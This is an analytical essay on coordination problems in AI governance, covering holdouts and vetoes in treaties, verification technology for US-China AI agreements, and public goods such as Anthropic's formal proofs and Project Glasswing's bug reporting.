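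The fourth partner's signature produces the surplus of 100 and saves the organizer the 30 it would lose on the three earlier signatures, so that partner gets half of 130, or 65. The third partner's signature is worth 100 plus a saving of 20, minus the 65 the organizer must later pay the fourth, so the third gets half of 55, or 27.5. By the same reasoning, the second gets 8.75. These three payments total 101.25, more than the agreement is worth. The organizer therefore never approaches the first partner, although all five countries could have gained.

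With n partners and a sunk cost of c per signature, Miceli and Segerson's result implies that the organizer will start only if the surplus is at least

(2ⁿ − 1 − n) × c

With a sunk cost of 10, the organizer starts only if the surplus is at least 10 for two partners, 110 for four and 5,020 for nine. Without sunk costs, the organizer always starts. The last partner then takes 50, the one before it takes 25, and the organizer keeps only 6.25, but the agreement still goes ahead. In this model, signing late affects how the parties divide the surplus, but only sunk costs can prevent an agreement.

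### Conditional signatures and refunds

The organizer can protect itself by reserving the right to cancel the earlier deals if a later one fails. If a party refuses, the organizer then loses only the gain it hoped for, and Miceli and Segerson show that all the parties end up with equal shares, 20 each in the example. An entry-into-force clause gives similar protection in a treaty, since ratification does not bind a government until enough others have ratified. The clause helps only if governments also postpone the expensive steps, because a government that closes its laboratory on the day it signs cannot recover the loss if the treaty never takes effect.

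If all five countries sign at the same time, none has committed resources it can't recover while another is still bargaining. But each country still has a veto, and if all five insist on 25, their demands add up to 125.

Refundable pledges limit the risk in another way. Each country deposits 10 and gets it back if the others don't join. Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2021) point out in *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding* that such assurance contracts can still fail through miscoordination, because a country that expects the others to refuse neither gains nor loses by signing. A refund bonus gives it a reason to sign by paying those who signed if the agreement fails. Suppose the bonus is 2 and the terms on offer are worth 20 to each country. A signer gets 20 if everyone joins and 2 if not, while a country that refuses gets nothing, so signing is best whatever the others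 do.

The same three economists tested refund bonuses with people who each owned part of a project site. Marginal Revolution's *Breaking Ground* (2026) reports that by the second half of the sessions, the bonus had raised sales by 35%, and groups reached the required number of sellers nearly twice as often. Refunds without a bonus may do less. *No Refund, No Problem* (Jacobson and Spraggon, 2025) found that contributions to a public good were only slightly higher when players automatically got their money back after a failure. Bonuses can also encourage strategic holdouts if the terms are still negotiable. Once four countries have signed, the fifth can threaten to refuse, which would leave whoever guaranteed the bonuses owing 8.

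### More vetoes, less agreement

Too many vetoes can waste a resource even when nobody is trying to be last. In 1998 the law professor Michael Heller called this the tragedy of the anticommons. Heller concluded that many Moscow buildings stood empty while kiosks crowded the streets outside because anyone who wanted to use a building needed permission from several agencies. Sawers (2010) disputes this in *Reevaluating the Evidence for Anticommons in Transition Russia*, arguing that credit was scarce, kiosks were cheap, and taxes, corruption and organized crime discouraged larger businesses.

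The same mechanism can operate outside the Moscow case. Buchanan and Yoon (2000), in *Symmetric Tragedies*, imagine a car park where drivers need a green permit from one person and a red permit from another. Suppose the number of drivers falls steadily from 120 to zero as the total price rises from nothing to $12. A single owner would charge $6, admit 60 cars and earn $360. Two permit sellers would charge $4 each, admit 40 cars and earn $320 between them. With five permits, each from a different seller, the total price would be $10, only 20 cars would park, and revenue would fall to $200. Each seller ignores the sales that the others lose when it raises its price. As the number of sellers grows, use of the car park and revenue both approach zero.

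Buchanan and Yoon assume that the sellers cannot agree on a joint price, but even parties who can negotiate may take a very long time to agree. *Delay in Multilateral Bargaining under Complete Information* (Cai 2000) models one player who bargains with each of the others in turn, with everyone fully informed. When the players are patient, long delays can occur, and they lengthen quickly as the number of players grows. If there are many players, they may never agree.

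*Commitment and Conflict in Unanimity Bargaining* (Miettinen and Vanberg, 2024) traces delay to public promises. Before each round, every player can announce a minimum share, and the announcement may become binding, as it might when a president promises voters not to accept less. Under unanimity, there is always an equilibrium in which everyone makes extreme demands and hopes that the others will have to back down. When all but one must agree, the delay disappears, because the proposer leaves out the player who demands the most, and players compete to avoid being left out. Miettinen and Vanberg cite the Turkish president's public demands when Finland and Sweden applied to join NATO, which observers took as an attempt to win concessions from other members.

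The result assumes that excluding a player does not reduce the surplus. An arms agreement that leaves out one of two rivals has hardly any surplus to share. Lowering the number of required votes from five to four removes a country's formal veto, but the other countries still need it to join if the agreement would achieve little without it.

### When unanimity is the best available rule

International organizations keep unanimity rules partly because they cannot force members to obey a majority. *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations* (Maggi and Morelli, 2003) models members who vote repeatedly on joint actions that work only if everyone takes part. In its two-country example, an action brings each country a benefit of 1, at a cost of 0.5 to a country in favour and 1.2 to a country against. When the two disagree, acting gains one of them 0.5 and loses the other 0.2, for a net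 gain of 0.3. Before they know which side they will be on, both would therefore prefer a rule under which one approval is enough.

The country that opposes the action must still be willing to lose 0.2. Suppose each country is equally likely to be for or against any action, independently of the other, and one breach ends all cooperation. The average gain per decision is 0.2 if one approval is enough and 0.125 under unanimity. The reluctant country will comply with the one-approval rule only if it values the next decision at least half as much as the present one. If it values the next decision less than that, the one-approval rule collapses and unanimity is the best the two countries can sustain. Under unanimity, no country has to act against its own interest, so the rule needs no enforcement.

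Governments care less about future cooperation when they expect to lose office soon or when the organization rarely makes decisions. Maggi and Morelli also find that an organization may do best with unanimity for high-stakes issues and majority voting for the rest. Side payments to outvoted members make majority rule easier to sustain, unless members discount the future heavily enough. This suggests that an AI agreement between the United States and China would have to start by giving each country a veto. The stakes are high, the decisions would probably be few, and neither government could make the other comply.

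### Holdouts in the laboratory

*Land Assembly without Eminent Domain* (DeSantis, McCarter and Winn, 2018) reports an experiment with the same number of parties as the example above. One buyer had up to five rounds to acquire four properties from four sellers. Each property was worth between 100,000 and 150,000 laboratory dollars to its owner. The buyer had to pay for every accepted offer even if the set was never completed, and could then resell the properties already bought for only 100,000 each.

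In the basic version, 48.3% of sellers refused an offer that was worth more to them than their property. On average, the best offer they refused exceeded the property's value by 53,702 laboratory dollars, or about $3.25 in real money. Half of the 24 negotiations in which a deal could have benefited everyone failed. DeSantis and colleagues then raised sellers' property taxes in line with the highest offer they had refused. About as many sellers held out, but for roughly half as much, and 79% of the mutually beneficial deals succeeded.

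Other experiments are less discouraging. DeSantis and colleagues report an average failure rate of 9.8% in earlier studies, though the rates ranged from zero to 59.4%. *An Experimental Study of the Holdout Problem in a Multilateral Bargaining Game* (Cadigan, Schmitt and colleagues, 2009) found that holding out was common and usually profitable, but that nearly all deals eventually went through when players had several rounds. *Holdout* (Collins and Isaac, 2012) found that conditional contracts made bargaining more successful, although buyers ended up not much better off. *Contracts, Behavior, and the Land-assembly Problem* (Swope, Wielgus and colleagues, 2011) suggests that going last may not be an advantage, contrary to the usual theory.

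Buyers are sometimes to blame for holdouts. In Winn and McCarter's *Who's Holding Out?* (2017), players lost 18.8% of the available surplus, much of it because buyers offered too little. A powerful country that complains about a holdout may likewise have offered too little.

### Vetoes in treaties and parliaments

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear test explosions, but it takes effect only when 44 named states have ratified it. These states took part in the final negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors. Thirty-five of them have ratified. Of the other nine, China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified; India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed; and Russia withdrew its ratification in November 2023. More than 170 states have ratified the treaty, but any one of these nine can keep it from taking effect.

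Some of these refusals look sincere. India wanted the nuclear powers to commit to disarming by a fixed date, and it objected to a rule that the treaty could not take effect without India's signature. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, and many opponents doubted that the United States could detect cheating or keep its weapons reliable without tests. Russia said it was matching the American position. The treaty has had some effect without being in force. Its seismic monitoring network operates, and from 1999 to 2024 only North Korea carried out a nuclear test explosion. But members cannot demand an on-site inspection until the last of the 44 ratifies.

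Negotiators drafted the treaty in the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which now has 65 members and decides by consensus. When India blocked the final text there, Australia took it to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3. The Conference has not produced a treaty since. In 2009 its members agreed to negotiate a ban on making nuclear material for weapons, but Pakistan then blocked the talks from starting. Pakistan argues that a ban on new production would lock in India's larger stockpile. That may be a real loss for Pakistan rather than a bargaining position.

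Poland-Lithuania is the most notorious case. From the middle of the seventeenth century, the *liberum veto* allowed a single deputy to end a session of parliament and void everything it had passed. During the thirty-year reign of Augustus III, which ended in 1763, only one session passed any laws. Neighbouring powers that gained from this failure bribed deputies to use the veto, so a deputy could have a reason to block a law without wanting a larger share of its benefits. The nobles sometimes got around the veto by forming a "confederation", whose sessions decided by majority. The constitution of 1791 abolished the veto, but Russia invaded the following year, and by 1795 Poland's neighbours had divided up the whole country.

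### Who could hold out from an AI agreement

The United States and China can each block an agreement between them, and neither can turn to another partner that would ask for less. China could ask for an end to the controls on advanced chips, including the November 2026 limits on renting computing power abroad. That concession would be awkward, because a halt would have to limit chips. The United States could ask for intrusive inspections, or for Chinese companies to stop publishing the weights of their strongest models.

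China could also have a sincere objection, because a halt might freeze its companies in second place. Pakistan has a similar fear about its stockpile. The Americans would worry about who stops first, because their lead of about three months would disappear if their companies stopped three months before China's. The side that had not yet stopped could then demand new terms. Smaller matched steps would reduce this danger. In the five-country example, if each country irrecoverably lost 1 instead of 10 by signing, the agreement would need a surplus of 11 instead of 110.

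A wider treaty would let other countries set conditions for joining. The Netherlands could ask for compensation for ASML's lost sales, and Taiwan for security guarantees. China would probably object to Taiwan's signing as a state, so a rule that required Taiwan's formal ratification could cause a deadlock before negotiations over AI began.

Companies could also hold out for concessions. If five developers planned to delay their most capable models until they had tested them, the last to agree could demand an exemption for a model it was about to release. A developer of open-weight models could ask for more, because one release would give everyone the capability the others were holding back. The concessions a holdout can demand therefore grow with the harm it could do alone.

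### Getting past a holdout

Side payments are the obvious way to win over an honest holdout, but paying for restraint can reward a country for becoming dangerous. In 1994 North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium programme in return for two power reactors and 500,000 tons of fuel oil a year. The deal collapsed after 2002, and North Korea tested its first nuclear bomb in 2006. Some holdouts will not accept payment. Buchanan and Yoon warn that a "genuine zealot" may be indifferent to compensation, and a developer convinced that humanity needs superintelligence quickly could be one. The other parties can also make refusal less attractive, as the tax did in the laboratory and as members-only rewards and trade penalties do among states.

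A minimum participation clause lets a treaty take effect once a set number or share of parties has joined. If the threshold is four out of five and all five are willing, no single country can block the treaty. A badly chosen threshold can still let one country block it. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change needed 55 ratifications, including industrialized countries responsible for 55% of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. After the United States, with 36.1%, refused to join, the treaty could not take effect without Russia's 17.4%, because the remaining countries accounted for only 46.5%. Russia ratified in late 2004, a few months after the European Union agreed to terms for its entry into the World Trade Organization.

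The Chemical Weapons Convention avoided this problem by requiring ratification by any 65 states. Hungary became the 65th in October 1996, and the treaty took effect 180 days later. The US Senate approved it five days before that date, and Russia joined later in 1997. But a low threshold does not always draw in the countries that matter. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons took effect in 2021 after 50 ratifications, and no nuclear-armed state has joined it. An AI treaty on this model could bind its members without delay, but it would not reduce the danger from a powerful non-member.

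Removing vetoes also leaves the parties that lose them less protected. Miettinen and Vanberg recall a trade-off that James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock described in the 1960s, in which requiring more members to agree makes a decision less likely to harm any one of them but slows the group down. In the example with five countries, a four-fifths rule that binds everyone would let four of them take all the benefits and leave the burdens to the fifth. One compromise lets members veto a proposal but requires several vetoes to stop it. Mapping Ignorance's *Majority with veto rule versus unanimity* (2018) describes a proof that some such rule is efficient for every problem of the kind studied.

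The case for vetoes is strongest when weak parties hold them. The two countries that would first sit on the Executive Council in MIRI's draft treaty need protection least. A smaller country's best safeguard would be its freedom not to join, but the coalition expects to override that freedom if the country tries to build superintelligence.

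## One party can build a coordination tool, but every party must adopt it

A coordination tool is an AI system that helps parties reach, verify or enforce agreements. A country can veto an agreement, but it cannot easily stop others from building the tools the agreement would need. Development follows the best-shot rule, because one successful developer is enough. Adoption follows the weakest-link rule if the tool is useless until every required party accepts it.

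Suppose four developers each have an independent 30% chance of building a working tool. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. If four parties each have an independent 70% chance of adopting the tool, the chance that all four adopt it is 0.7⁴, or 24%. The chance that someone builds the tool and everyone adopts it is 0.76 × 0.24, or 18%.

More developers would help very little. With eight, the chance of a working tool rises to 94%, but the overall chance rises only to 23%, and no number of developers can raise it above 24%. With the original four developers, the overall chance would be 40% if each party's chance of adopting rose from 70% to 85%, or 37% if only two parties had to adopt the tool.

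Developing the tool has its own free-rider problem, because each developer may wait for another to pay for it. How serious this is depends on whether anyone can make money from the tool.

### What Forethought proposes to build

*Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes six kinds of tool. Three would help rivals who do not trust one another.

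- **Confidential monitoring.** One organization wants to prove something to another without opening its files. The two hire an AI auditor and agree on the questions it will answer. The auditor examines the data, requests anything that seems to be missing, and sends both sides its conclusions and an assessment of whether it had enough access. It then deletes the data.
- **Arbitration.** The parties to a contract agree in advance that an AI system will settle their disputes. The system collects records, hears both sides and explains its ruling. It can also release money held in escrow. A party that objects can pay for a second review, bring in human auditors or go to court.
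- **Neutral mediation.** A mediator receives private information from each side's AI negotiator, keeps it from the others and looks for terms that everyone would accept. Economic theorems rule out a mediator that finds every good deal and never rewards lying, so Forethought aims only to make lying rarely worthwhile.

Language models can already perform basic versions of many of these steps, but Forethought considers the more demanding uses infeasible for now. Nobody can yet make automated negotiation secure enough for high stakes. AI arbitrators cannot reliably weigh conflicting digital evidence about real-world events, and their developers cannot prove that they are neutral. Confidential monitoring is even harder, because its most useful applications need extreme reliability. Forethought suggests starting with legal, financial and supply-chain audits, where mistakes would do less harm than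 in a treaty.

Businesses have good reason to pay for tools that make negotiation and arbitration cheaper. Forethought expects governments to adopt these tools more slowly, especially in diplomacy. It also doubts that the market will pay for confidential monitoring, which may need a large upfront investment and would spread its benefits across many people. Philanthropists and governments would then have to fund it.

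Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, is more optimistic about the market. Customers would like proof of which model they are using and whether the provider keeps their data, and one verification system could show that a company complies with many different rules. These predictions are compatible because they concern different buyers. A bank will pay for protection against criminals and careless suppliers, but few companies will pay for what a treaty between the United States and China would need, a system that could withstand a determined attack by either country's intelligence agencies.

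Some likely buyers of coordination tools are dangerous. Forethought warns that confidential tools could help companies fix prices or help a small group plan a coup. Conspirators need to trust one another, so a tool that makes trust easier could increase the harm small groups can do.

### How ready verification technology is

There is much more detailed research on the technology for checking compliance with AI agreements. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) assessed states' ability to verify different kinds of agreement, both at the time and after five years of serious effort. They made deliberately pessimistic assumptions, for example that developers can train large models across many small data centres.

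| Agreement | Verifiable in 2025? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Pool resources for an international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Share AI chips or knowledge of AI risks | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | Yes, on the same condition |
| Regulate computing in data centres | No | Yes |
| Detect and respond to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

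A limit on training, such as the one in MIRI's draft treaty, means regulating computing in data centres. Harack and colleagues propose that a country's data centre produce cryptographic commitments as it works. These are short strings that identify data without revealing them. The country would later bring the data to a neutral data centre built and guarded jointly by both sides. There, the strings would prove that nobody had altered the data, tests would check the data against the rules, and only the results would leave the building.

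The commitments could come from the AI chips. Some of the newest chips already support "confidential computing", which keeps data hidden from outsiders while the chip processes it. Harack thinks this is probably good enough for commercial models but not for state secrets. If governments wanted new security features, they would have to wait several years for enough new chips to come into use.

Harack and colleagues say that separate devices that record traffic between machines might take only several months to design, build and install, but that the difficulty, cost and time of installing them on a large scale remain open questions. The devices would cost money, slow down computing and create some risk to secrets.

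Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, are more cautious about the hardware. They describe six largely independent ways to check large-scale AI work. Whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and intelligence gathering need little new technology, but nobody knows how well they would work against a loyal and secretive team. The other three use chip features, network taps, and sensors that measure things such as power use. Baker and colleagues expect cheats could get around all three until researchers make substantial progress.

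Since then, engineers have begun building and testing parts of such a system. Harack describes a demonstration in which the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic ran mutually inspected code on private data without revealing the data to one another. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes the engineering firm's pilot, which uses network taps on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips and repeats computations to check them. Testing on a rack can reveal faults, but a frontier data centre holds tens of thousands of chips. At the startup Lucid Computing, a government-funded team attacks verification equipment and publishes the results, including the failures.

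*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record all traffic into and out of a data centre without relying on any processor that both sides must trust. Someone would still have to check that the declared work matched this raw evidence. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls control through hardware feasible in principle but "unevenly mature in practice". In the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (1 December 2026), David (in Somerville), a self-described non-expert, judged the tools still unready for use.

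Perfect monitoring of declared data centres would not reveal hidden ones. The security researcher Janet Egan says in the Center for Humane Technology interview *We Need AI Treaties. This is How We Get Them* that a lot of the world's computing power is probably already untracked. Enforcement will also get harder if dangerous capabilities start to need fewer chips, as Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) note in *How to Catch a GPU*.

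### Who builds the tool

The 18% figure assumes that a party's willingness to adopt a tool does not depend on who built it. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected backdoors in its H20 chips. Nvidia denied having any, but an outsider cannot easily check, because nobody can inspect the entire structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. China would have similar doubts about a verification feature that an American company had built into a chip.

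Suppose one party builds a tool and will certainly use it, but each of the other three is only 40% likely to adopt it. The chance that all four adopt it is 6%. If the four developed it together and each became 85% likely to adopt it, that chance would be 52%. Even if joint development had only a 50% chance of producing a working tool and the lone developer were certain to succeed, joint development would be better, because the chance of all four adopting a working tool would be 26% rather than 6%.

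Network devices and sensors suit joint development better than AI chips do because they don't need the most advanced manufacturing. Harack and colleagues suggest that rivals could make these devices together in older factories or test one another's. They also want open projects to develop verification equipment that anyone can examine. But a developer who knows the tests can train a model to pass them, so they recommend publishing the system's design and keeping the content of the tests secret.

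Some Chinese researchers also favour shared work. Dong, in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, argues that scientists should build technology that reduces the need for political trust instead of waiting for that trust. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by American, Chinese and other researchers, explores how the two countries could conduct research that both would trust. Officials and companies would still have to accept the results, but they might more readily accept equipment that their own scientists had tried to break.

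### How a working tool changes the bargain

A tool can also reduce what parties must give up under an agreement. According to David (in Somerville), a treaty to pause AI training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. With good verification, the data centres could keep running existing models while other countries checked that nobody was training new ones. A government that would refuse to shut down its data centres might accept this arrangement.

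The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar choice over the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, which banned a class of missiles. Inspectors needed to know what was leaving a Soviet missile factory, but the Soviets did not want to reveal how their permitted missiles worked. In the Center for Humane Technology interview, the technology policy researcher Tim Fist credits an X-ray scanner that could measure a missile's diameter without exposing the rest of its design. But the scanner did not start operating until 1990, so the two governments had agreed in principle to scanning before they had the machine.

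Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, argues that the access needed to check compliance also exposes secrets, and that better AI analysis extracts more evidence of compliance and more secrets from the same records. Better detection could therefore make a country less willing to let inspectors in. Daley adds that verification cannot create a shared interest in restraint. A country that expects a small lead in AI to become a lasting monopoly has little reason to give its rivals advance warning of what it is training.

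### How seismologists learned to monitor nuclear tests

The effort to ban nuclear tests shows how research, trust and consent affect one another. In 1958, scientists from eight countries on both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva and outlined a worldwide network of about 170 land stations to monitor a ban. A few months later, the United States reported that its underground tests showed that detection was harder than the scientists had thought. The Soviet negotiators objected to reopening a question that both sides' experts had settled.

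The United States then funded research on its own. Project Vela, which began in 1959, paid for seismology and for about 120 standard stations in some 60 countries, whose records scientists anywhere could use. None of this required Soviet consent, and American seismologists became much better at telling explosions from earthquakes.

The improvement did not lead to a quick agreement. In early 1963, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year, while the United States wanted seven. Each number was a political judgment about how much doubt a government could tolerate, and Daley notes that neither came from a technical expert. The treaty the two countries signed later that year left out underground tests, the ones that needed inspections.

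Shared technical work resumed in 1976, when an international group of scientists in Geneva began designing a system for exchanging seismic data. In the 1988 Joint Verification Experiment, American and Soviet teams measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. The measurements helped settle a long dispute over how to estimate the size of an explosion from its seismic waves. A 1974 treaty that limited underground tests to 150 kilotons took effect in 1990.

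Negotiations for a complete ban on nuclear tests began in 1994 and took less than three years. Negotiators saved a lot of time by building on a monitoring system that scientists had already tested. But governments were ready to negotiate mainly because the Cold War had ended. Better detection had not been enough, since many seismologists thought by the early 1980s that they could verify a ban on all but very small tests, and the American government still declined to resume talks in 1982. The ban is still not in force, because its ratification rule gives too many states a veto.

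Seismologists also had the advantage that seismic waves cross borders, so the United States could learn much about Soviet tests from stations elsewhere. Satellites can show a data centre's size and power supply, but not what its chips are computing, so Harack and colleagues think outside observation is of limited use for checking rules on computing. AI verification will depend more on every party adopting the tools than seismic monitoring did.

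### Funding tools before there is an agreement

Governments can pay to develop coordination tools without waiting for their rivals. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, proposes that CAISI and industry lead a consortium to build prototypes, hardware testbeds and a fully verifiable data centre. It also wants prizes and new federal research programmes. The proposal responds to a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research.

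The argument for starting early is strongest if danger could arrive suddenly. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) points out that people can often speed up a useful tool on their own, whereas delaying a dangerous capability may need broad agreement. Gaining even a few months could matter if the tool then arrived before the danger. Cankaya, in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, does not expect verification alone to change the minds of governments that now favour faster AI development. But if leaders became alarmed, they might not have time to start research on verification.

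Early funding can shorten the delay between a decision to cooperate and a working agreement, but it cannot make the parties decide to cooperate. Suppose each of four parties independently has a 70% chance of adopting a coordination tool, so the chance that all four adopt it is 24%. If preparation would save two years once they all agreed, the expected saving is just under six months. Until they agree, a finished tool does nothing to restrain a reckless developer. If work on the tool also raised each party's chance of adopting it to 75%, the chance that all four would adopt it would rise to 32%.

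Some of the money should therefore go to joint tests and open designs, even if a national project could produce a prototype sooner. The Institute for Progress suggests using the new US-China dialogue to prepare verification measures. The two governments could start testing equipment together before they agree on any limit.

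## Benefits that one actor can supply to everyone

Some AI benefits need no agreement among rivals, unlike equipment for monitoring a treaty, which is useful only if rival governments accept it. A company can repair a flaw in a free software library (ready-made code that other programs use) without asking its competitors, and they can all use the repaired version. A researcher can publish a mathematical proof, a tool for testing AI models, or an alignment method (a way of training a model to pursue the goals its developers intend). Creating any of these goods follows the best-shot rule. Whether delivering the benefits also follows that rule depends on what other people must still do to receive them.

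An open testing tool is almost a benefit that one actor can supply to everyone. Anyone can use it on an open-weight model without the developer's permission, and everyone can read the results. But if the results show that the model is dangerous, someone still has to act on them.

### Why one actor may pay

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson called a group "privileged" if at least one member gains enough from a public good to pay its whole cost alone. All three players in the earlier best-shot example gained that much, so they had to decide which of them should pay. That problem goes away when one member is much larger than the others. Suppose repairing a library costs $1 million and would save one cloud company $3 million and each of a hundred smaller firms $50,000. Only the cloud company would gain by paying for the repair alone, so the smaller firms can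 safely leave the repair to it.

Blomquist and colleagues apply Olson's idea to states. A great power might set and enforce AI safety standards for its own benefit, and other countries would gain too. They warn that great powers acting independently could also intensify a race, which would cancel some of the gain.

Even a privileged group may get too little of the good, because the member who pays ignores what the others would gain from more of it. Suppose spending x million dollars on repairs saves users a total of 20√x million dollars, and one company receives half of the savings. The company does best by spending $25 million, which maximizes its net gain, 10√x − x. The best amount for all users together is $100 million, which would save twice as much. No smaller user has a reason to add to the company's $25 million, because another dollar would save that user less than a dollar. If the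 largest company received only a fifth of the savings, it would spend just $4 million.

A few large technology companies pay for much of the work on open-source security. Google's OSS-Fuzz service has tested important open-source projects continuously since 2016. In March 2026, the Linux Foundation announced $12.5 million in grants from companies including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the Atlantic Council, the money is meant to help maintainers, the people who look after open-source projects, sort and fix a large number of reported flaws.

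Anthropic made a larger pledge in April 2026 for Project Glasswing, which gave selected defenders access to its Mythos Preview model. It pledged $100 million in model credits and $4 million in donations for open-source security, according to 量子位's *Claude狂挖3.8万个漏洞，竟然管挖不管埋？* (2026). The credits probably cost Anthropic less than their stated value, and they also advertise its products. Cash for maintainers brings a company fewer private benefits, which may be why companies have given less of it.

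Blomquist and colleagues suggest that calling AI safety a global public good might also lead companies to invest less in safety research, because others would expect them to give the results away.

### Proofs for 123 software libraries

OSS-Fuzz runs programs on large numbers of unusual inputs and looks for crashes. Testing cannot rule out every crash, because even a ten-byte input has about 10²⁴ possible values. A formal proof can cover all of them, but writing one used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presents proofs for 123 open-source libraries, written by Anthropic's model Claude in a project with a partner called Theorem.

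The researchers turned each of 239 existing OSS-Fuzz tests into a mathematical statement that the compiled program would finish normally, without a crash or memory error, on any input under 64 megabytes. Claude wrote the proofs, and the core of a program called Rocq checked them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the work took a few weeks. The proofs come to about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). That is too much for anyone to read, but anyone with a published proof can verify it by running the checker again.

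Users still need to know what the proofs cover. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) point out in *The proof is in the spec* that a checked proof applies only to its own specification and model of the machine. Claude's proofs describe single-threaded programs on a RISC-V processor with a fixed amount of memory. Far more computers use x86 processors, which are harder to model. The security firm Zellic and its partner V12 have since published a proof about a complete x86 program running on Linux. Leip (2026) describes this work as the start of a reusable method in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*.

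Proofs can be reliable for the code they cover. jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) quotes an experiment that ran a formally verified program 105 million times. The experiment found no memory errors in the verified code and two bugs, both in parts that the proofs did not cover.

Claude proved some of the libraries' code safe without changing it. People who already use that code under the conditions the proof describes can rely on the result without installing anything, so the proof is entirely a best-shot good. It provides knowledge and does not make the code any safer, although defenders can now spend their time elsewhere.

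The project made software safer by using Claude to find hundreds of bugs that earlier testing had missed and prepare fixes for them. One was a memory error in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. A fix like this protects people only after the library's maintainers accept it and users install the new version.

### Finding flaws and repairing them

Project Glasswing shows how far fixing software flaws can fall behind finding them. The table gives the figures Anthropic (2026) published on 2 November for flaws its models had found in open-source software.

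| Stage | Number of flaws | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Claude identifies a possible flaw | 37,966 | Anthropic |
| An outside firm reviews it | 6,376 | Six security firms |
| The maintainers receive a report | 5,087 | Anthropic or a security firm |
| The maintainers respond | 3,635 | Maintainers of the 680 affected projects |
| The maintainers release a fix | 629 | The same maintainers |
| Users install the fix | Unknown | Every user |

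One company could do the first step alone, but the last three depend on thousands of people it does not control. Maintainers had released fixes for 12% of the reported flaws. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) gives a much lower figure of about 4%, with 217 flaws fixed and 4,866 more reported to maintainers. That count comes from the security company VulnCheck, which used only the entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger.

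*Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) compares the two counts and explains that the 629 include every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, even if they never replied to the report. The higher number is therefore the better measure of repair. It still leaves out flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco have fixed in their own products.

Discovery is still outpacing repair. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) found that the number of possible flaws grew by 11,813 between early September and early November, while the number marked as fixed grew by 15. VulnCheck also misreads a jump in duplicates, from 2 to 1,670, as a sign that other people find and fix flaws while Anthropic's reports wait. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a repeat of another Anthropic finding, and says that many of the repeats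 had already gone to maintainers.

VulnCheck makes a better point about the burden on maintainers. Checking a false report takes time that a maintainer could have spent on a real flaw, so more reports can mean fewer repairs. The outside firms confirmed 94% of the flaws they reviewed, but Anthropic sent 3,225 findings directly to maintainers, many of whom had asked for unreviewed reports. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 that curl has published, 19 were not vulnerabilities, six were of low severity, and nine have yet to be assessed.

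Whoever finds a flaw can do some of this work. Cornelißen runs a smaller AI search that checks each finding and gives maintainers reproducible evidence. It has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and maintainers have fixed 80% of them. A small project can choose its cases more carefully than Glasswing, but the result supports devoting more resources to review, even if that means reporting fewer flaws.

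AI could also write the repairs. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to fix six serious, complicated flaws. The models seldom closed every route of attack without also changing how the program behaved. Some repairs passed the tests but left the cause in place. Both models are now out of date, and six flaws are a small sample. Requiring a formal proof that no input can crash the program could catch some incomplete repairs, because the checker would reject the proof if any input still could.

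Publishing a repair tool is not enough either, because someone else may still have to make it usable. Seven teams in a US government contest built systems that find, confirm and fix software flaws, then released the code. Chin, Kim and colleagues, at Georgia Tech and Microsoft, report that almost nobody outside the original teams could use these systems, because each depended on contest servers that no longer exist. They built software to run such systems on ordinary machines and adapted the winning entry to it, which then found ten previously unknown bugs in eight projects.

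None of this requires unanimity. Maintainers can fix their own project whatever the other 679 do, and a user who installs the fix is protected from that flaw even if others don't install it. Each repair therefore adds to the total benefit. Within a single organization, however, an attacker may need only one flaw. If a hospital uses 100 libraries with a serious flaw in each and installs 95 fixes, an attacker might still get in through any of the remaining five.

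### Who uses a published alignment method

Publishing an alignment method makes it available to all developers, but as with a coordination tool, they still have to adopt it. A developer that ignores the method could endanger everyone if its AI system is powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, whereas a hospital that skips a software update mainly endangers itself and its patients.

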